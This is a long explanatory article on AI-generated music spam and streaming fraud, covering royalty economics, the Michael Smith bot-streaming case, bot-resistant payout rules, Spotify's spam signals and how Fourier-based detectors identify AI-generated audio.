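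A few AI tracks earn most of the money, so the average makes spam look more profitable than it usually is. AI tracks were 5.1% of 185 million recordings, or about 9.5 million, and earned an average of about $1.40 each. At that rate, 6,000 tracks would bring in about $8,500 in five months and cost $126. But when the researchers looked at the January 2026 revenue of 9,891 slop artists (those with at least 30 tracks a month), they found that the large majority earned nothing.

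Wu and colleagues found no strong correlation between a slop artist's output and revenue, and some of the top earners released only 30 to 50 tracks a month. In the latest month of releases they examined, 254 slop artists had 1,772 tracks that reached 6,000 plays a month, while 2,196 other AI artists had 6,703. Slop artists had released more tracks in total, so a much smaller share of their tracks reached that level. The researchers couldn't explain the top earners' success and suspect that some of them use bots.

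These are estimates, because Spotify doesn't publish royalties for individual tracks. The researchers assumed that the 2026 pool matched the monthly average for 2025 and that every play is worth the same, although the real value depends on where the listener lives. They also counted any track with more than 1,000 total plays as eligible, without checking that those plays fell within 12 months. This probably makes the 7.15% somewhat too high, since a track that was briefly popular in 2024 would still be counted.

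The break-even figure leaves out the spammer's time. At a minute per song, generating 6,000 songs takes 100 hours, not counting the time to upload them. The pool also pays songwriters and publishers, and a spammer who deals only with a distributor may not collect that part. On the other hand, distributors deliver the same tracks to other services, which pay royalties too. One person can also have many artist profiles, and someone with 100 can make a profit even if 99 of them earn nothing.

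### Why bots can pay for themselves

A bot operator can profit from songs that aren't popular. Suppose a bot uses a $12-a-month subscription to play three-minute songs around the clock. It generates 14,400 streams in 30 days, worth about $40 at the study's rate, so the operator makes about $28 after paying for the subscription. The operator would break even at about 4,300 streams a month, or seven hours of music a day.

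A fraudster can profit by paying for accounts that play their own tracks, because the royalties an account generates depend on how much it plays, while its fee stays the same. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the pro-rata rule allows this. It also shows that finding the small group of artists who gain most from suspicious accounts is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and many real frauds may be much easier to spot. Still, a service can't ban everyone who listens all day, because some genuine subscribers do.

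### The case against Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran such a scheme from 2017 to 2024. He used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and automated programs to stream them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He ran as many as 10,000 bot accounts at once, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). Prosecutors said he used so many songs to avoid detection, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

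On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, less than the $10 million that prosecutors had alleged when they charged him. Earning the forfeited amount at $2.80 per 1,000 streams would take about 2.9 billion streams, which fits the prosecutors' description. That is about 14,000 streams for each of 200,000 songs over seven years, across several services.

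Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department described the fraud as "super intelligence"-assisted, though Smith needed only a way to make passable songs in bulk. Most of his scheme predated Suno and Udio.

Prosecutors had asked for close to four years in prison, Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. They stressed that Smith had run the scheme for years and had lied when streaming services questioned him about suspicious activity. His lawyers argued that he should avoid prison, partly because the fraud hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters.

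Smith's fraud took only a small share of each musician's royalties. He made about $1.2 million a year on average, while Spotify alone paid out $10 billion in 2024. Even if all his income had come from Spotify, a musician earning $10,000 that year would have lost little more than a dollar. Together, musicians lost $8 million, less whatever his bots' subscriptions added to the royalty pool. Since no individual musician is likely to notice such a small loss, the services have to find the fraud themselves.

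According to Cooke, this was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the US and one of the first in the world, after an earlier case in Denmark. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, had told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk. One prison sentence may change that perception somewhat, though prosecutors can pursue only a few large cases.

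### Fines and the Streaming Integrity Initiative

Spotify also introduced charges for artificial streams in its 2023 overhaul. Ghosh and colleagues say that it detects them with its own models, which draw on data such as location and listening patterns, and issues fines when it judges too many streams fraudulent.

How well a fine deters fraud depends on how often Spotify catches it. A track with 3,000 artificial streams earns about $8.40. If Spotify withheld that money and imposed a hypothetical fine of $10 whenever it caught such a track, it would need to catch about 46% of them to make the scheme unprofitable, ignoring the cost of the bots. A higher fine would work at a lower detection rate but would do more harm to musicians fined by mistake, for example because someone else aimed bots at their songs.

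Fraudsters can buy artificial streams from other companies instead of building their own bots. In April 2025 IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, reported a large operation by Brazilian authorities against JustAnotherPanel, a service that supplied a network of resellers. Closing such a supplier can disrupt many schemes at once, at least until its customers find another.

IFPI also wants distributors to stop more of the fraud before tracks reach a streaming service. On 14 September 2026 it launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, an agreement on anti-fraud measures that includes Universal and Sony (Fielding, 2026, *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*). IFPI's head, Victoria Oakley, and Mitch Glazier, who leads the American record labels' association, had argued in *End Streaming Fraud* that fraudsters exploit gaps throughout the supply chain. The initiative's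 campaign website, *KEEP MUSIC SOUND. End Streaming Fraud*, calls on streaming services, distributors and content aggregators to act together.

Streaming services and distributors each have only part of the evidence of fraud. A streaming service can detect that 500 accounts play the same obscure songs all night, while the distributor knows who receives the money. A distributor can refuse a customer whom another distributor has caught, but only if the companies share that information.

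CD Baby joined the initiative, but some key distributors had not signed up at launch (Houghton, 2026, *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*). This weakens the initiative because fraudsters can move to a distributor outside the agreement, as long as Spotify accepts its deliveries. Universal sued DistroKid the day after the launch, so the industry is also using the courts to pressure distributors.

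### How another revenue rule would change the incentive

Under a user-centric rule, a streaming service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays. A bot account can then earn its operator no more than the account's own subscription fee, minus the service's cut.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero compare the two rules using an example with two artists and three listeners. One listener plays Artist 1 a hundred times, another plays Artist 2 ten times, and the third plays Artist 1 ten times and Artist 2 twenty times. Suppose the first listener is a bot run by Artist 1, each listener pays $10, and the service passes on $7 of each fee.

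| Rule | Artist 1 without the bot | Artist 1 with the bot | Profit after the bot's $10 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $3.50 | $16.50 | $3.00 |
| User-centric | $2.33 | $9.33 | –$3.00 |

The bot also cuts Artist 2's income from $10.50 to $4.50 under the pro-rata rule, but it doesn't change the $11.67 that Artist 2 gets under the user-centric rule. Ghosh and colleagues proved that no number of bots can lower other artists' income under any rule that divides each subscriber's fee separately.

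The proof assumes that the fraudster pays for the accounts. Someone who hijacks other people's accounts could still profit, because the victims pay the fees. Spotify also offers free accounts funded by advertising, which Ghosh and colleagues leave for future research.

A user-centric rule also makes the value of a stream uneven. If a subscriber plays one song in a month, that stream earns the artist $7, while each of another subscriber's 1,000 streams earns less than a cent. Ghosh and colleagues proved that any rule that makes bots unprofitable can, in principle, produce unlimited differences in pay per stream. They propose a compromise that pays the same amount for every stream until a subscriber's entire fee has gone to artists. After that, more plays only divide the fee into smaller parts. To make up for this, the service keeps more of the fees of people who listen little. In a test on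 the listening histories of about 583,000 people, this rule gave the most even pay per stream of the three bot-resistant rules they compared.

In 2023, Deezer announced a simpler restriction, a limit of 1,000 streams per user in its royalty calculation. If the limit is monthly and a stream is worth the same as in the Chicago estimate, a bot's 14,400 streams would earn $2.80 instead of $40, far less than a $12 subscription. Deezer also doubles the weight of artists with over 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, but even a doubled payout of $5.60 wouldn't cover the subscription. The limit also affects genuine fans, since 1,000 three-minute songs a month is less than two hours of music a day.

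Under all of these rules, spammers can still earn money when real people play their tracks, but the rules can reduce what very short tracks earn. The listener who plays 31-second rain recordings for eight hours every night generates almost 28,000 streams a month. At the full rate, those streams would earn about $78, over six times the $12 subscription price. Under a user-centric rule with a 70% payout, they could earn at most $8.40.

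## The signals Spotify uses to identify slop and spam

Spotify identifies slop and spam by combining evidence about how people respond to a track, how its uploader behaves, what the metadata contains and whether the audio seems AI-generated. "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own," the company wrote in its October statement, which Stereogum quotes. Spotify hasn't published how it weights each signal, or how strong the combined evidence must be before it stops recommending a track.

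### What Spotify has disclosed

The October statement also lists tactics that Spotify looks for. Spotify had already named most of them when it announced the filter: mass uploads, duplicates, search manipulation and artificially short tracks. The new one is "spammy playlist networks". Spotify had promised to add signals as new schemes emerged, and according to TechSpot, Duboff said a "big team" looks for new methods spammers might use.

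Before the six months of changes to its recommendation system, Spotify studied tracks that people skipped or rejected, EconoTimes reports. Spotify hasn't said how it chose these tracks, but it probably looked at ones that people rejected unusually often, since people skip hits too. It found that the tracks were consistently slop or spam, which suggests that rejection is a useful signal. But a study of rejected tracks can't show how much slop people never reject, for example because it plays in the background.

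In August 2026 Spotify wrote that it strives to keep spam, slop and low-effort content out of recommendations "based on available signals". This wording doesn't guarantee that Spotify will catch all such content or avoid excluding legitimate tracks.

### Listener engagement and feedback

High skip rates can probably help identify weak music made to fill playlists and songs that don't match their titles. But the rate also depends on who hears the track. If Spotify recommends a metal song to people who like quiet piano music, most will skip it because the recommendation was poor. People who play a symphony may skip to their favourite movement. Many listeners probably skip difficult music, such as free jazz, in the first minute, even if a few love it.

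Skip rates also fail to identify some slop. Someone who falls asleep to a rain track won't skip it, whether it's a real recording or one of hundreds that a spammer generated. A 31-second track is easy to finish, and bots can play any track to the end. Houghton says the filter analyses skip rates and listener flags. If it used only those, much of this slop would get through.

Direct feedback, such as telling Spotify that you don't want to hear a song, is a clearer signal than a skip, because people skip for many reasons. Far fewer people give it, though, so most obscure tracks will have none. A group of people could also abuse it by reporting a musician they dislike.

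### Why low play counts can't decide alone

Low play counts don't reliably identify slop. AI tracks are less popular on average, but most human-made tracks also have hardly any plays. At the rates that Wu and colleagues found for January to May 2026, a sample of 1,000 AI tracks and 1,000 human-made tracks would include 927 AI tracks and 675 human-made tracks with negligible plays, so 42% of these low-play tracks would be human-made.

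The proportion is higher on Spotify, because human-made tracks are more numerous there. The study's figures imply about 9.5 million AI tracks and 31 million human-made ones among the classified releases since January 2024. At the same rates, about 70% of the low-play tracks would be human-made, so a filter that excluded all low-play tracks would mostly affect human musicians.

A higher cut-off makes the signal even weaker. If Spotify set the cut-off at 1,000 plays during the five months, 48% of the tracks below it in the equal sample would be human-made, so the signal would be hardly better than chance.

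Whether people return to an artist may be a better measure. Wu and colleagues looked at musicians who had released a hit, meaning a song in the most-played 1% of AI-generated tracks or of human-made tracks. For human musicians, the median number of plays per day was 16 times as high for tracks released after the first hit as for earlier ones. For AI musicians, it was only five times as high. Spotify may use something similar, but it can't help with unknown artists, because they haven't had a hit.

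### Upload patterns

Spotify can use upload patterns to judge a track even if nobody has played it. Wu and colleagues compared AI musicians, defined as anyone who has released at least one AI-generated track, with recently active human musicians.

| Average since January 2024 | AI musicians | Human musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks released | 27 | 13 |
| Tracks per month | 5 | 1 |
| Time between releases | 16 days | Over 50 days |

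These averages wouldn't identify a spammer, because releasing a single every 16 days isn't especially suspicious. The heaviest uploaders are much easier to spot. A filter for artists with at least 30 tracks a month would have caught more than half of the AI tracks released in October 2025 while flagging only 3% of AI artists.

The 30-track threshold would also have caught some human artists, and perhaps more of them than AI artists. Wu and colleagues counted 9,891 AI artists above it. If human artists averaged 13 tracks each, the 31 million human-made tracks came from roughly 2.4 million artists. If one in 200 of those artists released music at that pace, 12,000 would have been above the threshold. The real number is unknown because Wu and colleagues applied the threshold only to AI artists.

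Some legitimate music arrives in bulk. Domenico Scarlatti wrote 555 keyboard sonatas, so a pianist who records them all has 555 tracks to release. Labels that reissue old classical recordings may deliver thousands of tracks, and producers of sleep sounds or instrumental beats may release something every day. Spotify could look at how long the uploading lasts, since a reissue often comes in one burst while a spammer may continue for months, but the daily producers would still look like spammers.

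Wu and colleagues think the number of genres a musician covers may be the strongest indicator of slop. The most varied 1% of AI musicians each covered more than 12 genres, and some reached 57. It's hard to believe that anyone knows 57 genres well, so these musicians are probably trying everything, hoping for a hit. But composers of background music for film and television also work in many genres, so the finding would be more useful with the same figure for the most varied human musicians. Spotify hasn't said whether it uses this signal.

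Spotify said in 2025 that the filter would tag uploaders as well as tracks. This should make it harder for a spammer to hide by spreading 600 songs across 60 artist names, if Spotify can tell that the same person is behind them. But the filter could also tag an innocent musician because she shares a label or an account with a spammer.

### Metadata, short tracks and playlists

Metadata is most useful for finding duplicates. A song often appears legitimately as a single, on an album and on a compilation, usually under the same title. Identical audio under different names is suspicious, though old classical recordings can also fit this pattern. Once the copyright has expired, several labels may issue the same performance, each with its own cover and wording of the title.

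Search manipulation is harder to define. "Rain Sounds for Sleeping Babies" is full of popular search terms, but it may also be an accurate description. A cover of a famous song has to name the song, and a recording of Bach has to name Bach. A filter that counted popular search terms would flag all of these. To avoid this, it would also need to check whether the title is accurate, perhaps by comparing it with the audio.

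Track length is easy to measure, but an album may well contain a 35-second interlude, and some punk songs are barely longer. Short length is therefore much stronger evidence when it recurs across an uploader's tracks than when it appears in a single track. Three hundred tracks of 31 to 35 seconds from one person would be difficult to explain as an artistic choice, although a library of sound effects might have a similar pattern.

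Spotify hasn't explained what it means by "spammy playlist networks". They are presumably groups of playlists that spammers set up to promote their own tracks, perhaps with a few popular songs to attract listeners. But small labels also make playlists of their own artists, and a musician may not know that a spammer has added her song to a playlist to make the playlist look respectable. If Spotify treated every track on that playlist as suspicious, it would penalize her for something the spammer did.

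Wu and colleagues examined the non-personalised songs that Spotify suggests after a given track. The suggestions included AI music for 93% of AI tracks, but for only 16% of human-made tracks. Similar genres explained only a small part of the difference. Spotify could use these suggestions to find more AI music, starting from AI tracks it has already identified, although being suggested alongside an AI track isn't evidence of spam.

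### AI detection tools

The outside detectors Spotify uses estimate whether software generated the audio, not whether the track is slop. Since Spotify allows AI music, a positive result shouldn't be enough to exclude a track. That result presumably counts for more when the uploader has also delivered hundreds of songs in a month. A negative result doesn't rule out spam, because people can make it too.

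The detectors also make mistakes, and people can alter a track's audio to evade them, which may put honest musicians at a disadvantage. In 2025 Spotify said its AI credits were not about "down-ranking tracks for disclosing information about how they were made". But it does use the results of AI detectors to decide what to recommend. Someone who openly credits Suno may lose recommendations because of a detector's result, even if the credit itself has no effect.

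### How combining signals helps

Imperfect signals combined can be far more accurate than any one of them, as long as their errors differ. Suppose a million new tracks include 200,000 spam tracks, and each of three signals flags 80% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate music. These rates are invented, since Spotify hasn't published the real ones.

| Tracks that the filter excludes | Spam | Legitimate | Legitimate share |
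|---|---|---|---|
| Those that one signal flags | 160,000 | 80,000 | 33% |
| Those that all three flag, if mistakes are independent | 102,400 | 800 | 0.8% |
| Those that all three flag, if half of each signal's mistakes are the same tracks | 102,400 | 40,100 | 28% |

If the signals' errors are independent, a legitimate track has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering all three. Requiring all three also makes the filter miss more spam, because some spam tracks trigger only one or two. Spotify can ease this trade-off by adding the signals into a score, so that one very strong signal makes up for a weak one.

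The last row shows the effect of signals that are wrong about the same tracks. It assumes that 5% of legitimate tracks, such as sleep sounds and classical reissues, trigger all three signals. The filter then excludes 40,000 of them, and more than a quarter of its exclusions are wrong. In this case, requiring three signals is hardly more accurate than using one, and it catches less spam.

Legitimate music that looks like spam in one way often does so in others. A producer of sleep sounds may upload a lot, use titles full of search terms, keep the tracks short and have few followers. All four traits follow from the kind of music she makes, so they aren't independent signs of spam. Adding a second or third AI detector may not help much either if the detectors were trained on similar music and misclassify the same songs.

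Combining signals from different sources makes it more likely that one will correct an error in another. A pianist who uploads all 555 Scarlatti sonatas looks suspicious from her upload count, but her audio is human-made, and people who like Scarlatti may play the recordings to the end. Spotify could also compare tracks with others of the same kind, such as rain recordings with other rain recordings. It hasn't said whether it makes such allowances.

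*Detection and measurement of near policy violating content in online platforms* describes a method from Pinterest, the image-sharing service. The method relaxes the thresholds on signals from the content itself, then looks for images that resemble the ones it has found. On a music service, it could find altered copies of a spam track. But if it wrongly flagged one human-made rain recording, it might also flag others that sound like it.

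Spotify has a good reason to keep its thresholds secret. If it announced that it flags anyone who uploads 30 tracks a month, spammers would upload 29. But the secrecy also prevents honest musicians from knowing which habits to avoid. Spotify could publish general advice, such as how to deliver a large back catalogue without looking like a spammer.

### Tracks that Spotify never recommends

An unknown musician needs recommendations to get plays. If Spotify treats her lack of plays as a sign of slop or spam, it will recommend her less, and she'll get even fewer plays. The filter would then seem to have been right about her, even though too few people had heard her songs for Spotify to learn whether listeners liked them.

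Spotify can avoid part of this problem by using rates instead of totals, though a song that nobody has heard has no skip rate. If 600 of 1,000 listeners skip a song, its true skip rate is probably between 57% and 63%. If six of ten skip it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so it makes sense to recommend the song to more people to learn more.

In the Chicago data, it is hard to separate listeners' taste from what Spotify exposes them to. In November 2025, Wu and colleagues mapped 33 million tracks at the core of Spotify's recommendation network, where a chain of suggestions leads from any track to any other. AI tracks were 5.1% of the catalogue but only 1.2% of this core. The researchers take this as a sign that listeners strongly prefer human-made music.

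Some of the gap exists because nearly all AI tracks in the study are recent, and recent tracks of every kind are less common in the core. Among tracks released since January 2024, AI tracks were about 18% of the catalogue and 6% of the core. That is still a large difference, and listeners' preferences probably explain some of it. But about 85% of the recent tracks without an AI label were outside the core too. Most of these are presumably human-made, and their absence from the core doesn't mean that listeners tried them and didn't like them.

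The spam filter had barely started when the researchers mapped the network, so it probably had little effect on these shares. The filter may have affected the play counts from January to May 2026, because by then Spotify was excluding tracks from recommendations. If Spotify uses low play counts to confirm that its exclusions were correct, it is partly measuring the effect of those exclusions.

In 2025, Spotify said it would address the risk of mistakes by introducing the filter cautiously. Excluding fifty million tracks in less than ten months could still be conservative if there is enough spam. Caution should reduce the number of legitimate tracks that the filter excludes, but it doesn't help those already excluded by mistake. They have to find listeners through searches, fans and other people's playlists before the engagement signals can count in their favour.

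Spotify could look for such mistakes by recommending a random sample of excluded tracks to people who like similar music. It could then compare the excluded tracks' skip rates with those of new tracks that the filter hadn't flagged. Testing 10,000 tracks with 100 plays each would take a million plays, which is very few for a service of Spotify's size. Some people would hear spam, or at least the first few seconds of it. Spotify hasn't said whether it runs such tests.

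## How software detects AI-generated audio

In a survey by Deezer and the research firm Ipsos, 97% of respondents couldn't tell fully AI-generated tracks from human-made ones, according to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025). Software can do much better, because generators leave small, regular traces in the audio. Detectors that use these traces have identified almost all Suno and Udio songs in some tests, but they can fail on new generators and on tracks that are only partly AI-generated.

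### Spectrograms and average spectra

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 48,000 for each second of sound. A Fourier transform converts a short stretch of these numbers into a list of frequencies and their strengths. Repeating this for successive stretches produces a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing strength. A bass note appears as a line near the bottom, and a cymbal crash appears as a bright smear that reaches the top.

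Averaging a track's spectrogram over time gives its average spectrum, which in most music is strongest at low frequencies and falls steadily toward high ones. Over several minutes, melodies and drum hits average out to this smooth slope, but a sound that stays at exactly the same frequency shows up as a peak.

### Why generators leave regular peaks

Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* that the decoder, a common component of music generators, creates such peaks. Many generators first produce a compact code for a song, which the decoder then expands into audio.

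The decoder contains several upsampling layers, each of which lengthens the signal by a fixed factor, *k*. Each layer inserts *k* − 1 zeros between neighbouring numbers. With a factor of 4, the values 5, 7, 6 become 5, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 6. A short filter then blends neighbouring values to fill the gaps.

The zeros are what cause the peaks. If the original signal has values s[0], s[1], s[2] and so on, at a rate of R per second, its strength at frequency f is the size of this sum:

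S(f) = Σ s[n] × e^(−2πi × f × n / R)

Raising f by R adds a whole number of turns to each term and leaves it unchanged, so S has the same value at f, f + R, f + 2R and so on. These repetitions don't matter in the original signal, because a recording with R values per second can hold only frequencies up to R/2. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum, but they give the signal *k* times as many values per second, so it can hold frequencies up to *k*R/2. The repetitions now fall within that range and become part of the sound.

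The signal inside a decoder is usually strongest at zero frequency, partly because the layers add constant offsets. Each repetition copies this peak, so others appear at R, 2R, 3R and so on. A layer with a factor of 8 creates five peaks, counting the one at zero. The filter is unlikely to remove them all, because it has only a few adjustable numbers.

The next layer copies these peaks along with the rest of the signal. Encodec, an open-source program that compresses and reconstructs audio, has layers that lengthen the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a combined factor of 320. The theory predicts 161 peaks, spaced 150 Hz apart in the version that produces 48,000 values per second. Afchar and colleagues plotted the signal after each of Encodec's layers and found peaks in the predicted places.

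The researchers also checked whether the peaks depend on the training music. They trained another audio codec, DAC, four times: twice on one music collection, with different random starting values, and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, though their heights varied slightly. A company therefore can't remove the peaks just by training on more or better music, and would have to change the decoder's design.

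*MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, also found these traces in AI music. They became much clearer after a second Fourier transform, applied to the spectrum itself. Evenly spaced peaks are a repeating pattern, which is what a Fourier transform picks out. The study also found flaws that people might notice, such as sung sounds that only resemble words and instrumental parts that no human could play.

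### From peaks to a detector

Afchar and colleagues' detector isolates the peaks by computing a track's average spectrum and subtracting its lowest nearby values, which removes the slope. It normally uses only the range from 5 to 16 kHz, which contains little melody and lies below the point where MP3 compression cuts off the sound.

A simple classifier called logistic regression then multiplies the value at each frequency by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the track is AI-generated. It learns the weights from examples, with positive weights for frequencies where generators leave peaks and negative weights for the frequencies between them.

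The classifier has about 10,000 weights, which is tiny for a modern AI model. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that his team started in 2022 with more complicated methods, out of a reflex "to try to do AI to capture AI".

Afchar and colleagues compared their detector's results with those published for SpecTTTra, a 20-million-parameter model trained on spectrograms. The table shows the share of songs that each system classified correctly.

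| Songs | In the training data? | Fourier detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Yes | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% | 78% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% | 96% |

The comparison between the Fourier detector and SpecTTTra isn't entirely fair, because the Deezer researchers had to use different human-made songs after copyright prevented them from getting the ones used to test SpecTTTra. The Fourier detector failed on Udio 32. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions, which would have moved the peaks. SpecTTTra still identified 96% of the Udio 32 songs, so they must contain other traces that the Fourier detector doesn't use.

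### Detectors based on learned features and reconstruction

The SpecTTTra detector learns cues from spectrograms. Another type of detector uses CLAP embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a sound produced by a general-purpose audio model. Both can pick up traces that nobody thought to look for. But they may also learn accidental differences between the AI and human songs in their training data, such as genre or recording quality, and it's hard to tell which cues they rely on.

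Reconstruction-based detectors avoid most of this problem. Researchers pass human-made songs through a codec, which compresses and reconstructs them, then train a model to tell the originals from the copies. Since each pair contains the same music, the model has to learn the traces the codec leaves. However, researchers need the codec that the music generator uses, or one like it, and companies such as Suno don't publish theirs.

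### The Chicago test on 2,000 songs

Wu and colleagues compared these approaches on the same songs. They used 1,000 AI songs from Suno and Udio, and 30-second previews of 1,000 human-made songs released before 2021, which can't have come from either generator. For the Fourier method, they tested an open-source version, not the one Deezer runs.

A detector gives each song a score and flags those above a threshold chosen by its operator. Raising the threshold reduces the false positive rate, the share of human-made songs it flags, but lets more AI songs through. The table shows how often each detector would score a random AI song higher than a random human-made one, and how many AI songs it caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

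| Detector | AI song scores higher | AI songs caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 99.97% | 99.6% |
| Reconstruction | 97.2% | 68% |
| CLAP | 94.4% | Not reported |
| SpecTTTra | 67.1% | Not reported |

The Fourier detector's overall accuracy was also 99.6%. The reconstruction detector did almost as well in the middle column, but it missed about a third of the AI songs when the researchers allowed almost no false positives. The last column is more relevant to Spotify because a service that checks millions of tracks needs such a strict limit on false positives.

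SpecTTTra did little better than guessing, although it had correctly classified at least 96% of most versions in its developers' own test. The Chicago researchers say that detectors depend heavily on the audio they were trained on. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little unless someone has tested the detector on other music.

The Fourier result is more convincing because it held up in an independent test, but its false positive rate is imprecise. A rate of 0.1% is one wrongly flagged song among the 1,000 human-made songs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%. The researchers also took the 99.6% from a curve drawn from the test songs themselves, and a threshold that suits those songs may do slightly worse on others.

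Using older songs may also make the task too easy. Musicians now use software to separate finished recordings into their parts, for example for remixing, and some of these programs contain the same kind of upsampling layers as generators. A human-made track from 2026 could therefore have faint traces that a track from 2015 lacks. A test on recent songs by musicians who can document how they made them would show whether detectors mistake such tracks for AI-generated ones.

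None of these numbers are Spotify's error rates. Spotify hasn't named the companies that supply its AI detectors, so its tools could be better or worse than any of these. It also combines their results with other signals.

### What a small error rate means at Spotify's scale

Even a 0.1% error rate produces many mistakes on a service as large as Spotify. The table assumes that Spotify receives 100,000 tracks a day, half of them human-made, and that its catalogue contains about 176 million human recordings. The 176 million figure is the Chicago study's 185.6 million unique tracks minus the 5.1% that are AI-generated.

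| Human-made tracks checked | Wrongly flagged at 0.1% | Wrongly flagged at 0.56% |
|---|---|---|
| One day's uploads (50,000) | 50 | 280 |
| One year's uploads (18.25 million) | 18,250 | 102,200 |
| The whole catalogue (176 million) | 176,000 | 986,000 |

Deezer may make a similar number of mistakes each day. In July 2026 it reported receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*. The remaining uploads are fewer than 90,000 human-made tracks, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean fewer than 90 false positives a day. Hiru News reports Moussallam's statement that Deezer's false positive rate has stayed low, but gives no figure.

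A flag is much more reliable for a new upload than for a track already in the catalogue, because AI tracks make up a far larger share of new uploads. Among a day's 100,000 uploads, the Fourier detector would catch 49,800 AI tracks and wrongly flag 50 human ones, so about one flag in 1,000 would be wrong. In the whole catalogue, it would flag 9.4 million AI tracks and 176,000 human ones, so about one flag in 55 would be wrong, even though the detector's error rates are the same in both cases.

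Spotify could avoid most of the catalogue's false positives by skipping older music. Few people were releasing AI songs before 2024, and the roughly 132 million recordings that came out before then would account for about three quarters of the mistakes. Uploaders can enter a false release date, but Spotify knows when it received each file.

False positives are unlikely to be spread evenly among musicians. A detector that wrongly flags one song may flag others by the same musician, because she uses the same instruments and software. Producers of electronic drones might be especially at risk, since a steady high tone doesn't average out over a track. A few musicians might then be flagged with every release, while most would never be. If each track instead had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, a musician with 200 songs would have an 18% chance of at least one.

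### New generators

A generator with a different decoder can produce peaks in different places or none at all. But a detector may work on a new generator without retraining if the generator uses a codec the detector was trained on.

Wu and colleagues trained a reconstruction-based detector to identify songs from DiffRhythm and ACE-Step, which Deezer's detector had missed. It identified over 99% of the songs, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. But it doesn't work on Suno or Udio, whose codecs are private. A service may need several detectors to cover all the generators, and each would add some false positives.

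Companies must keep retraining their detectors as generators improve, according to Bob Sturm, who studies AI music at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. In comments reported by Hiru News, he called this an arms race. Spotify also expects detection to get harder.

The Fourier research suggests that whether a detector keeps working depends on how the generators improve. Training the same model on better music would make its songs more pleasant without hiding the peaks the detector looks for, but a new decoder could defeat the detector immediately. The detector's supplier can then generate songs with the new version and retrain on them, which should be quick for a model with only 10,000 weights. The detector would miss tracks from the new version that arrive in the meantime, unless Spotify checks them again later.

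Retraining on altered songs also restores much of the accuracy that detectors lose when people change the audio to evade them.

### AI-assisted tracks

A detector trained on fully AI-generated and fully human-made songs has only two answers, neither of which fits an AI-assisted track.

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer (2026) tested detection on tracks that combine human and AI-generated stems (parts of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums). They took 150 songs with separate vocals and accompaniment, passed one or both stems through Encodec to imitate AI generation, and remixed them at five volume levels. Their Fourier detector made no mistakes on mixes where neither stem or both stems had gone through Encodec.

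The detector's results on the hybrid tracks depended on which part was AI-generated. The table shows how often it flagged the whole track as AI-generated.

| Level of the AI part | AI vocals, human accompaniment | Human vocals, AI accompaniment |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the original (−12 dB) | 12% | 97% |
| Half (−6 dB) | 31% | 99% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| Double (+6 dB) | 79% | 99% |
| Four times (+12 dB) | 89% | 100% |

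The researchers think the accompaniment matters more than the vocals because drums and cymbals dominate the high frequencies the detector uses, and because singers pause between phrases. A singer who records her own song over an AI backing track would almost certainly get the same result as someone who typed a prompt into Suno. A band with an AI singer would escape detection almost half the time.

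The usual false positive rate comes from tests on entirely human-made songs, so it doesn't count cases like the singer's, which could be the more common mistake. If 1,000 of the 50,000 human tracks that arrive in a day had AI accompaniment, the detector would flag about 987 of them as AI-generated, almost 20 times the 50 ordinary false positives.

Rigaud and colleagues separated the vocals from the accompaniment and tested each on its own, but this worked badly. When only the accompaniment was AI-generated, the detector still flagged the human vocals as AI in 94.7% of songs. The separation software spreads traces of AI generation across both parts.

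The researchers then developed a method that uses the timing of the traces. It splits the song into two-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how strong the AI traces are and how loud the vocals and accompaniment are at different frequencies. If the traces vanish whenever the singer pauses, the vocals are probably AI-generated. A small neural network learns such patterns, and the method averages the network's results over the whole song.

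Detection is less accurate on shorter pieces of audio. A basic detector wrongly flagged 0.025% of ten-second pieces of human-made music, 0.5% of two-second pieces and 2% of one-second pieces. Averaging the results from many pieces reduces the effect of these errors.

The new method was much better than separating the parts first, but it still had trouble with human vocals over AI accompaniment. This is the hardest case because the accompaniment leaves traces throughout the song, so it's difficult to tell whether the vocals add any. The method also made more mistakes when it had to estimate the loudness of each part from the finished mix, as a streaming service would have to.

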